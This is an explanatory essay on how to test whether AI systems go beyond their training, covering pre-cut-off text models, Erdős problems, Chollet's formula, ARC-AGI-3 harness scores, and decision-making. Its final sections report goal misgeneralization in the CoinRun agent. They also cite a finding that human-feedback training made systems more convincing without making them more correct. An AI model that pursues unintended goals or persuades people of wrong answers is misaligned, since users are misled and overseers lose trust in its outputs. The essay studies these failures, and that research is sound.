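Keeping later text out of the training data has proved difficult, because old books can be misdated or carry modern introductions and footnotes. Although Levine and colleagues filtered their collection, an earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The larger model has some information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. They also used recent versions of Claude to judge the larger model's answers during fine-tuning, and the smaller model wrote in numbered lists like a modern website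 after this kind of training. Leaks of later text matter less for the programming test than they would for a test of scientific discovery, because a stray footnote is more likely to mention the United Nations than to explain Python.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with a model called TypewriterLM. They collected 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913 and removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. In fine-tuning, they accepted a reply only if its words came from an old source passage or from a short list of common words like "the" and "this". To look for leaks, they measured how improbable the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events, in bits per byte:

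BPB = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

A higher figure means the model predicted the text less well. For models trained on old text, the figure rose for events after their cut-off, while for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly level across the centuries. This confirms that the old-text models lack most later knowledge. But the figure measures broad trends, and one leaked paragraph about curved space-time could spoil a test of general relativity without affecting the trend.

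None of these models is close to a fair candidate for Hassabis's test. Luo and colleagues compared several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, most with four possible answers. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on text from before 1900, scored 23.9%, about the same as guessing. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%. The comparison is partly unfair to the models trained on old text, because some questions in such tests concern things that did not exist in their period. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and its twin shrank by about half.

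People have tried the physics anyway. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at a test like Hassabis's. *GPT-1905*, whose cut-off was chosen to fall just before special relativity, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text. If models this small fail to derive a theory of gravity, the most likely explanation is that they are bad at physics in general, so the failure wouldn't show that they lack a specific ability to make discoveries.

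The supply of old text limits how capable these models can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Much of the text is badly transcribed. In their experiments, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%. Both teams used mainly or only English text, although Einstein and many of the physicists he built on published in German.

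Telling a powerful modern model to forget would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that asking a model to behave as if it had an earlier cut-off does not reliably remove what it learned later. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes changing the model itself. Developers would remove a theorem and everything that implies it too directly, then ask the model to derive the theorem again. They would check the result with a proof checker or a hidden set of tests. However, it is difficult for them to know what they have removed. The model may recall the theorem by another route if they remove too little, or lack the mathematics it needs if they remove too much.

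Testing a system on invented physics avoids the problem of forgetting. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving a system an artificial world with hidden laws and asking it to find a simple theory of that world. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides a physicist's work into four parts for such tests: finding a regularity in observations, stating it in a form that someone else could apply, using it to make predictions, and reviewing the theory. Testers can make as many worlds as they like, so no book could contain the answers. The laws of these worlds would still have to differ from ours in more than their constants, or a model could reuse textbook physics with new values.

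### Papers published after the cut-off

Ordinary commercial models have training cut-off dates too, so testers can compare how they perform on papers published before and after those dates. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with 30 papers, turning each into a series of research steps for an AI agent to complete. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the papers published after its cut-off. *InquiTree* concludes that good scores on standard tests may give an illusion of discovery.

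*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) found a smaller effect with a different task. It gives a model a new technology and asks it to rank existing technologies by whether the new one depends on them. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct technologies are near the top. Models typically scored only 0.02 to 0.06 higher on problems from before their training cut-off, whose answers they may have read, than on later problems.

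The two results need not conflict, since having read a paper may help a model more when it reconstructs the whole investigation than when it only ranks a list. Papers from different years also differ in other ways, which weakens both comparisons. If research in a field has moved on to harder questions, a model will do worse on recent papers even if it remembers none of the old ones. Thirty papers are too few to separate these explanations confidently. Some of the cut-off dates in *InquiTree* are also estimates, so a few papers may be wrongly classed as published before or after the cut-off.

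### Unsolved problems in mathematics

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks tests of discovery by the strength of the evidence they provide. Rediscovering a known law is weak evidence. A discovery is stronger evidence if the system had no data from after a certain date, and solving an open problem is the strongest. The paper adds that testers should record the question, the system and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. Mathematics suits this approach because a program can check a finished proof.

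On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had obtained ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that each came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. Lean can verify a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at that point.

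The company had reason to be careful, because in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature but missing from the website that tracks the problems. Finding them was useful, but it was not an example of going beyond the training material.

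A correct proof of an open problem can be poor evidence of how a system performs in general. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce successes but not failures. Nobody can calculate a model's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried. The cost and the help that mathematicians gave are often unknown too. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed how many. The question of how much a mathematician helped also arises for the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude produced together.

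FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures designed to remove most of these doubts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, selected them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five AI systems one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help or internet access, but could consult a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checked that the proof was valid and that the system had not altered the conjecture.

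GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. This is only weak evidence that Astra is better, because a system with the same 3% chance on each problem would score zero about 13% of the time. The scores may also understate mathematical ability. A system could find a good argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks.

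By 29 October, AI systems and people had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch does not count outside solutions towards any model's score, because the work behind them did not follow its rules. The difference between two problems and 17 does not measure progress, because the later attempts used other models, larger budgets or both.

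The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Human referees need to check the results that lack Lean proofs.

Once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it. Epoch AI therefore plans to drop conjectures solved before a model's training ended and compare models on the rest. Every model it had tested by late October had a published cut-off of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions existed.

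First Proof, another project, uses problems that its contributors have solved but never published, so a solution is known to exist but nobody could have read it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers tried four AI systems in the second round, and that 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Thirty referees assessed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Unlike Lean, the referees could also consider whether an argument was original, which makes their grades more informative but more subjective.

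All of this rules out a memorized answer, but an Erdős problem is still a new, very hard case of a familiar task, proving theorems. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score each attempt, as a proof checker can, so mathematics is one of the easiest subjects in which to train a model heavily. Solving an Erdős problem is more impressive than adding in base 9, but adding in base 9 could be a better test of whether a skill survives a change of rules.

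New proofs differ in how far they go beyond earlier mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions often combine known ideas in a new way, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved first were obscure and needed only simple variations on standard techniques. Bloom makes an exception for a few, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers. OpenAI announced in May that an AI had disproved it, and Bloom calls such solutions a watershed. Quanta Magazine describes one earlier AI solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

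Most mathematicians also work by combining known ideas, so it would be odd to count this against a machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly accepts that recombination can be creative if no one had recognised the connection. These systems clearly exceed their training when compared with a simpler method, since no search for similar papers would have produced the missing proof. However, these tests have not required them to find the problems themselves. Hawkins grades tasks by how much they leave to the system, from a specific problem with instructions for solving it to a general field in which the system must find its own problems. FrontierMath Erdős supplies an exact statement of each problem, and Erdős and Bloom had already decided which ones were worth solving.

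## Learning a new skill after training

When an AI system proves an Erdős conjecture, it uses a skill that its developers worked hard to give it. Developers can raise a system's skill almost without limit by building in more knowledge or giving it more practice. Chollet would therefore measure how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't yet have. He offers this as a useful definition for research, not as the only correct one.

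### Chollet's formula

Chollet scores a system over a stated set of tasks, which he calls its scope. With slightly simpler symbols than his, the score is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much the tester values reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, the series of practice situations and feedback that a system goes through, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that gets there half the time earns about half the credit.
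- GD, or generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest successful behaviour in practice supplies.
- P, or priors, is the share of the solution that the system had before it began to practise.
- E, or experience, is the amount of relevant information that practice offered and the system did not already have.

Chollet measures these shares by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let H(S) be its length. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use x for free. If B is the system at the beginning and F is the shortest program that would have done best in practice, then

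P = [H(S) − H(S | B)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | B, F) / H(S)

To calculate E, one works out how much the new data at each step of practice would shorten the remaining description of S, given the system as it is at that step, then adds up these amounts and divides the total by H(S). Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution that practice explains, but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The formula fits the rest of his account, in which a task has zero difficulty if the simplest program that did best during practice also passes the test.

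Suppose the shortest good program for a card game is 100 bits long. Two systems each start with 20 bits of it, so P is 0.2 for both. The practice hands and the starting knowledge together leave 50 bits unexplained, so GD is 0.5. Each hand offers one bit of information that the learner could use and does not yet have. The first system reaches the required skill after 30 hands, which makes E equal to 0.3. The second is a slow learner that has to repeat the hands until it has played 130. Because it failed to absorb the information the first time, the same information keeps counting as new, and E is 1.3. If ω × θ is 1 and both systems always succeed, their scores are

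0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.3) ≈ 0.33

They now play equally well, but the first scores three times as high.

A pocket calculator scores zero at addition because it starts with the whole solution, which makes GD zero. A language model trained on a thousand worked examples of a task scores low on it for a similar reason, however well it performs. But P counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so the formula hardly penalizes a model for training on trillions of words about other things. Bach's complaint about the quantity of training text therefore has little force here, except where that text covered the task. Of the ideas considered so far, GD also comes closest to measuring how far a task goes beyond a system's training.

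Nobody can use the formula directly because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does something, though Chollet writes of computable approximations. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written partly as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's account inconsistent because he wants to measure general intelligence but admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Their complaint is mostly about the word "general". The formula gives a score for a stated scope, and testers who value different tasks will get different scores.

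### The first two ARC tests

In 2019, along with the formula, Chollet published a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as "delete everything except the largest shape", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that almost everyone has, for example that objects hold together and shapes can be symmetrical. Chollet intended this to keep P roughly equal for people and machines, while the small number of examples keeps E low.

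People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set, and between them they solved every puzzle in it. Programs did much worse. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a method called test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples that come with each puzzle, raised the contest's best score to 53.5%. Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds.

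The history comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The Foundation suspects that practice on similar puzzles explains part of the later success. A developer can ask a model to invent such puzzles, have a program check the answers, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. A hidden puzzle will then probably resemble something in the training data, so the model will have little to learn during the test.

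As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote during a test. The model receives the puzzles as grids of digits, and the instructions don't name the test or any colours. But Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This shows fairly clearly that its training included ARC material. It does not show how much, or whether Google included it on purpose, which the Foundation also leaves open.

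A small model gives a better idea of how far practice alone can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that the company trained from scratch only on ARC data. The network solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, with two attempts allowed per puzzle, and about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-1, training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The company reported these results itself, on public puzzles. Still, a network trained without any text can do well on a test meant to measure general intelligence, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is no longer much evidence of breadth.

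### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The Foundation responded by replacing the puzzles with games. A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action. It has to find out the rest by trying things, and each level builds on lessons from the earlier ones.

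The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the test. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This check is a rough, practical use of the program lengths in Chollet's formula.

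Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people solved each game, and a typical person might not be able to finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

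Scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is roughly the median number among the people who completed a level, and a is the number the AI system used, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people would score 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%, for the game. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

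In Chollet's formula, the scoring measures something close to E. It leaves out P, which the designers try to control by making the games strange. An AI system that has played a million similar games and one that has played none would get the same score for the same moves, although the second would rank far higher under the formula. The human testers didn't start from nothing either, since they were ordinary adults and many had presumably played video games.

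When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The highest score in the April version of its paper is 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the same model's score at launch as 0.25% and describes a stricter human baseline, the second-best of ten players. By 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model.

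### Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports very different results on 55 hidden games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when it grows too long. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

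| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued in July that the common harness understated its models. It said the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wants its models to score well, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found an effect in the same direction.

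The gap between Astra's scores shows that much of its trouble on the Standard harness came from losing its reasoning between moves, since it could work out nearly all the games with the same parameters. A person who forgot every thought between moves, except for a few lines on a notepad, would also play badly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

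However, TNW's headline goes too far. The adapter contains no strategies for the games, and similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, on public games that the Foundation describes as easier than the hidden ones, so better memory does not by itself make a weak model play well. TNW is right to object to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two models released in the same year.

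Harnesses made for particular games, however, may not help on others. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The designers had supplied the insight needed for the first game, and it did not transfer to the second.

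ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, which Astra did only in part. That requirement is reasonable for testing whether a model can identify what is worth writing down, but less so for testing learning, because no person has to play under that handicap.

In the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra reportedly used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games.

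The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing costs, although he lists computational efficiency among the things that could be added.

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. If those scores come from provider adapters, they should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%. Most of the smaller and cheaper models on the list still score below 6%.

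### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose about as fast as they could have. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but does not claim that it is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

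Its main reason is that the games are limited. They have a small grid, fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Few skills that people learn are like that. A new teacher has to manage a class that reacts differently each day, and nobody can say exactly what counts as success. The designers also meant people to finish each game in about 20 minutes, so even a perfect score gives no direct evidence about skills that take months to learn.

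The Foundation describes the ARC series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it plans new tests as systems pass the old ones. A system that fails at a game ordinary people work out in minutes cannot yet learn everything people can. Passing removes one reason to deny that a system can do so, but it is weaker evidence because the games do not cover every skill. The Foundation can therefore have good reason to add tests, even though critics could complain that it changes the standard each time a system meets it.

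### Whether the games became a trained task

Practice could spoil ARC-AGI-3 as it seems to have spoiled the earlier tests. A program can check whether a player has won, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on exploring them. A high score would then reflect broad practice at a known kind of task.

The Foundation tries to prevent this in two ways. It gave the hidden games different mechanics from the 25 public ones and made them harder, so that practising on the public set or on copies of it should help less. It also tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, because it says general intelligence means handling problems "that the system was not specifically designed or trained for", which is nearly the same as the first clause of the beyond-training definition. The exclusion matters because a narrow system can do surprisingly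 well. The winner of a preview contest in August 2025 was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and then searched for a way through each game. It scored 12.58% on that contest's hidden games, more than any leading general model scored on the full test in March.

The second safeguard depends on knowing how developers trained a model, and ARC Prize cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. Its post on Astra does not address whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. In April, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models still depended on task-specific training, and that they did well only in fields where they had enough knowledge and developers could check answers exactly. Either practice on similar games explains much of Astra's success or the April claim is false for Astra, and only OpenAI could say which.

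The other results do not settle the question. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on those of ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The developers may have trained the model on grid puzzles and not on games, or exploring and remembering over hundreds of moves may be harder for a smaller model.

Only some kinds of practice would undermine the result, though. Training on copies of the hidden games would be close to giving Astra the answers. Training on many unrelated games might have taught it to form a theory about an unfamiliar situation and test it efficiently, which is roughly what school is meant to teach people. Testers could tell these apart by making each new set of games less like any existing game. Astra's scores should fall only gradually if it has a general ability to learn, but much more sharply if it relies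 on practised tricks that no longer apply.

### Learning that lasts

Astra's parameters did not change as it learned from a game. It kept track of objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to a game mechanism. This is in-context learning over hundreds of moves, and it lasts only as long as the notes and saved reasoning are kept.

Lasting change to the parameters is usually called continual learning. Hassabis listed it in 2026 among the problems to solve before AGI, and there are good reasons to think AGI needs it. One is that a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens of notes each working day would fill the 175,000-token window OpenAI used for its games in less than 90 working days. It could then summarize its notes, which loses detail, or search them, which works only if it knows what to look for.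 Some skills are also hard to write down. Reading a manual, for example, does not make someone fluent in a language. And if a skill depends on a concept the model cannot represent, combining its existing concepts in a prompt may not be enough. The model that Levine and colleagues trained on pre-1931 text could write only the simplest Python programs after being given examples.

The opposite argument is that it should not matter where a system stores a skill. Chollet's formula supports this, because he defines the state of an "intelligent system" only as a string of binary digits that changes with experience. A frozen model together with a growing file of notes fits that definition, and it earns credit under the formula if it learns new games efficiently. A released language model on its own looks like what Chollet calls a "skill program", which is something an intelligent system produces,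 such as a finished network for playing one game.

Notes can also be very effective. In a separate test with tools for running code, Astra handled a maze game by writing one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrolling guards. A later session could run those programs without learning the maze again. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the manuals and scored 96.42. A change to GPT-5.6's parameters could not have been transferred so easily to another company's model. But Agno is a vendor describing its own product, and the manuals covered the same games that Gemini played. The result shows that notes can preserve what one model has learned and pass it to another, but it is little evidence of whether the second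 model would learn a different game any faster.

Changing a model's parameters also has drawbacks. A network trained further on new material alone tends to lose some of its earlier abilities, because the same parameters serve many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the loss but makes each update more expensive. If a model kept learning from its millions of users, the company running it would also have to decide whether what it learned from one user should affect the others, and the company's safety tests would have been run on a version that no longer existed.

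Test-time training, which did so well on ARC-AGI-1, shows that briefly changing a model's parameters can help. NVIDIA's team used it to win the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters that was also trained on artificial puzzles. Systems of this kind usually discard the change before the next puzzle, so the problem of forgetting doesn't arise. Neither of the harnesses ARC Prize used for Astra changes the parameters. The best results of 2026 on these games are therefore evidence of fast learning within a session, but not of progress on the problem that Hassabis named.

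The formula does not measure lasting learning either. For simplicity, Chollet assumed that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, though he wrote that the framework could be extended to learning over a lifetime. Such a test might give a system six weeks to learn an invented language with its own script. Testers would measure how much practice each new lesson required and check at the end whether the system had become worse at anything it could do before. If a model using notes learned as quickly as human students, it would be hard to argue that lasting learning requires changing the model's parameters. If its progress stalled once the notes became too long to use, the case for continual learning would be much stronger.

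## Decisions a system was not trained to make

The second clause of the beyond-training definition requires a system to act on decisions that nobody trained it to make. This clause is harder to apply than the one about tasks, because a system can carry out an unfamiliar decision with great skill and still do something nobody wanted. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of each ARC game, but its instructions told it that the goal was to win. Outside games, the goal may be unclear as well as the rules.

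### What makes an output a decision

Every decision a program makes is an output, but not every output is a decision. A reasonable minimum for a decision is that the system had several options and a goal, and that its choice depended on both. Decision theory usually expresses this as a formula:

choice = the option a with the largest Σ P(outcome | a) × V(outcome)

P is the probability of each outcome if the system takes option a, and V is how well that outcome serves the goal. Few real systems calculate this exactly, but the formula suggests a test. If someone removes the chosen option or changes the goal, the system should switch to another sensible option.

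A thermostat only partly passes. It can turn the heating on or off, and it responds to a change of goal, since turning up the dial makes it switch the heating on sooner. But it doesn't consider what its options will achieve. If the boiler is broken or all the windows are open, it keeps signalling for heat. Some definitions of an agent still include it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, and the oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) calls a design reactive if it consists of rules linking conditions to immediate responses. It cites an objection that a purely reactive agent can act only in situations its designers fully considered in advance. If so, no thermostat could meet the second clause.

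A chess engine passes the test. Its options are the legal moves, its goal is to win, and it compares the positions each move could lead to. If the rules forbade the move it ranks highest, it would choose another good one, and a programmer could make it play to lose by reversing the scores it gives positions. But it cannot offer to postpone the game when its opponent looks ill, because the program contains neither that option nor any goal the offer would serve. Another of the seven definitions, from 1997, requires a system to pursue "its own agenda" over time. On a strict reading, this excludes the engine because its agenda comes from its programmer.

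A software agent is a language model connected to programs it can operate, such as a browser. Suppose a user asks one to book a flight for under £200, and the cheapest costs £210. The agent could pay the extra, try another airport, wait for the price to fall or ask the user. Nobody has listed these options for the agent, and the user hasn't said how strict the limit is, so it has to find the options and interpret the goal before it can choose.

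Some philosophers demand more than this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe one view on which an agent must act from beliefs and desires, and another on which the fullest kind of agent can also reflect on its desires, like a person who wonders why she eats when she is anxious. Their own account does not require humanlike mental states. Neither does the second clause, because if it did, nobody could apply it without first settling whether machines have desires.

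The three-part account still leaves a practical problem, which is that observers seldom know what a trained network's goal is, or whether it has one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a method that infers this from behaviour. It compares two explanations of the path a system takes through a grid of squares. On one, the system is heading for some square. On the other, it follows a fixed rule that responds only to whatever is directly in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, then

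P(goal-directed | path) = p_goal / (p_goal + p_rule)

Here p_goal is the average probability of the path over all the possible goals, and p_rule is its average probability over all the fixed rules. In tests on simulated paths, a system scored over 99.9% if it always walked to the square its target had moved from, and about 7% if it wandered at random until it came across the only route it knew. The method can therefore detect a decision even when the decision is wrong. However, it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

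### Breadth and autonomy

A system's ability to make decisions is also different from its freedom to act on them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade these separately in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Their levels of AGI depend on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. A second scale has six levels of autonomy: no AI, a tool, a consultant that acts only when a person calls on it, a collaborator, an expert, and a fully autonomous agent. The two scales are related, because people are unlikely to give full autonomy to a system that performs badly. But Morris and colleagues point out that developers could build an AGI and choose not to let it act autonomously.

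Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy. It could translate, give advice and write code, but a person had to start each task and check the result. A Waymo self-driving car gets 2 for generality and 4 for autonomy. It can only drive, but it chooses its route and avoids obstacles without a driver, though it may ask a remote human for help in unusual cases. These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast between the two systems is hard to dispute.

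The autonomy ratings of a Waymo car and a chatbot don't show whether either can make decisions that go beyond its training. The car may make thousands of unsupervised decisions in a day, nearly all in traffic like the traffic it trained on. The chatbot could give a shopkeeper excellent advice about a situation no shop has faced before, but leave the shopkeeper to act on it.

Autonomy also depends partly on permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that giving a model tools can change its rating even if the model itself stays the same. If the second clause counted only decisions that a system carried out, a model could become an AGI when its owner connected it to a bank account and stop being one when the owner disconnected it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem because they define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. The second clause should likewise cover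 what a system would decide if people let it act. Testers can find this out in a simulation, provided the system behaves there as it would elsewhere.

### The coin at the end of the level

A trading program that stops when the market unexpectedly closes meets the second clause, but so does one that bets everything it has on the reopening. Most people would see stopping as good judgement and betting everything as a dangerous fault.

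Langosco and colleagues produced this kind of fault in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained a network by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

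In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the reward used to train it was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is a poor substitute for what they want. In one experiment the report describes, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

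Training on CoinRun's levels could not correct the mistake, because the best way to reach the coin was also the best way to reach the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such levels "non-distinguishing", since they never produce a training signal against the substitute goal. When several goals fit the training equally well, which one a network learns depends on how easy each is to learn.

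The agent can collect the coin without pursuing it, so its collection rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moves right, sometimes jumping. The trained agent mostly ran into the coin on its way to somewhere else. Armstrong and colleagues raised the figure to 71.70% with an algorithm that forms two hypotheses about the goal and asks a person to pick one. The algorithm belongs to a company that several of the researchers worked for, and the company's result covers only one game.

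The CoinRun agent may not have had a single goal. Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept running right all 114 times it got there. But another part of the system, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So the agent's actions fit a goal of going right, while its reward estimates fit a goal of reaching the wall.

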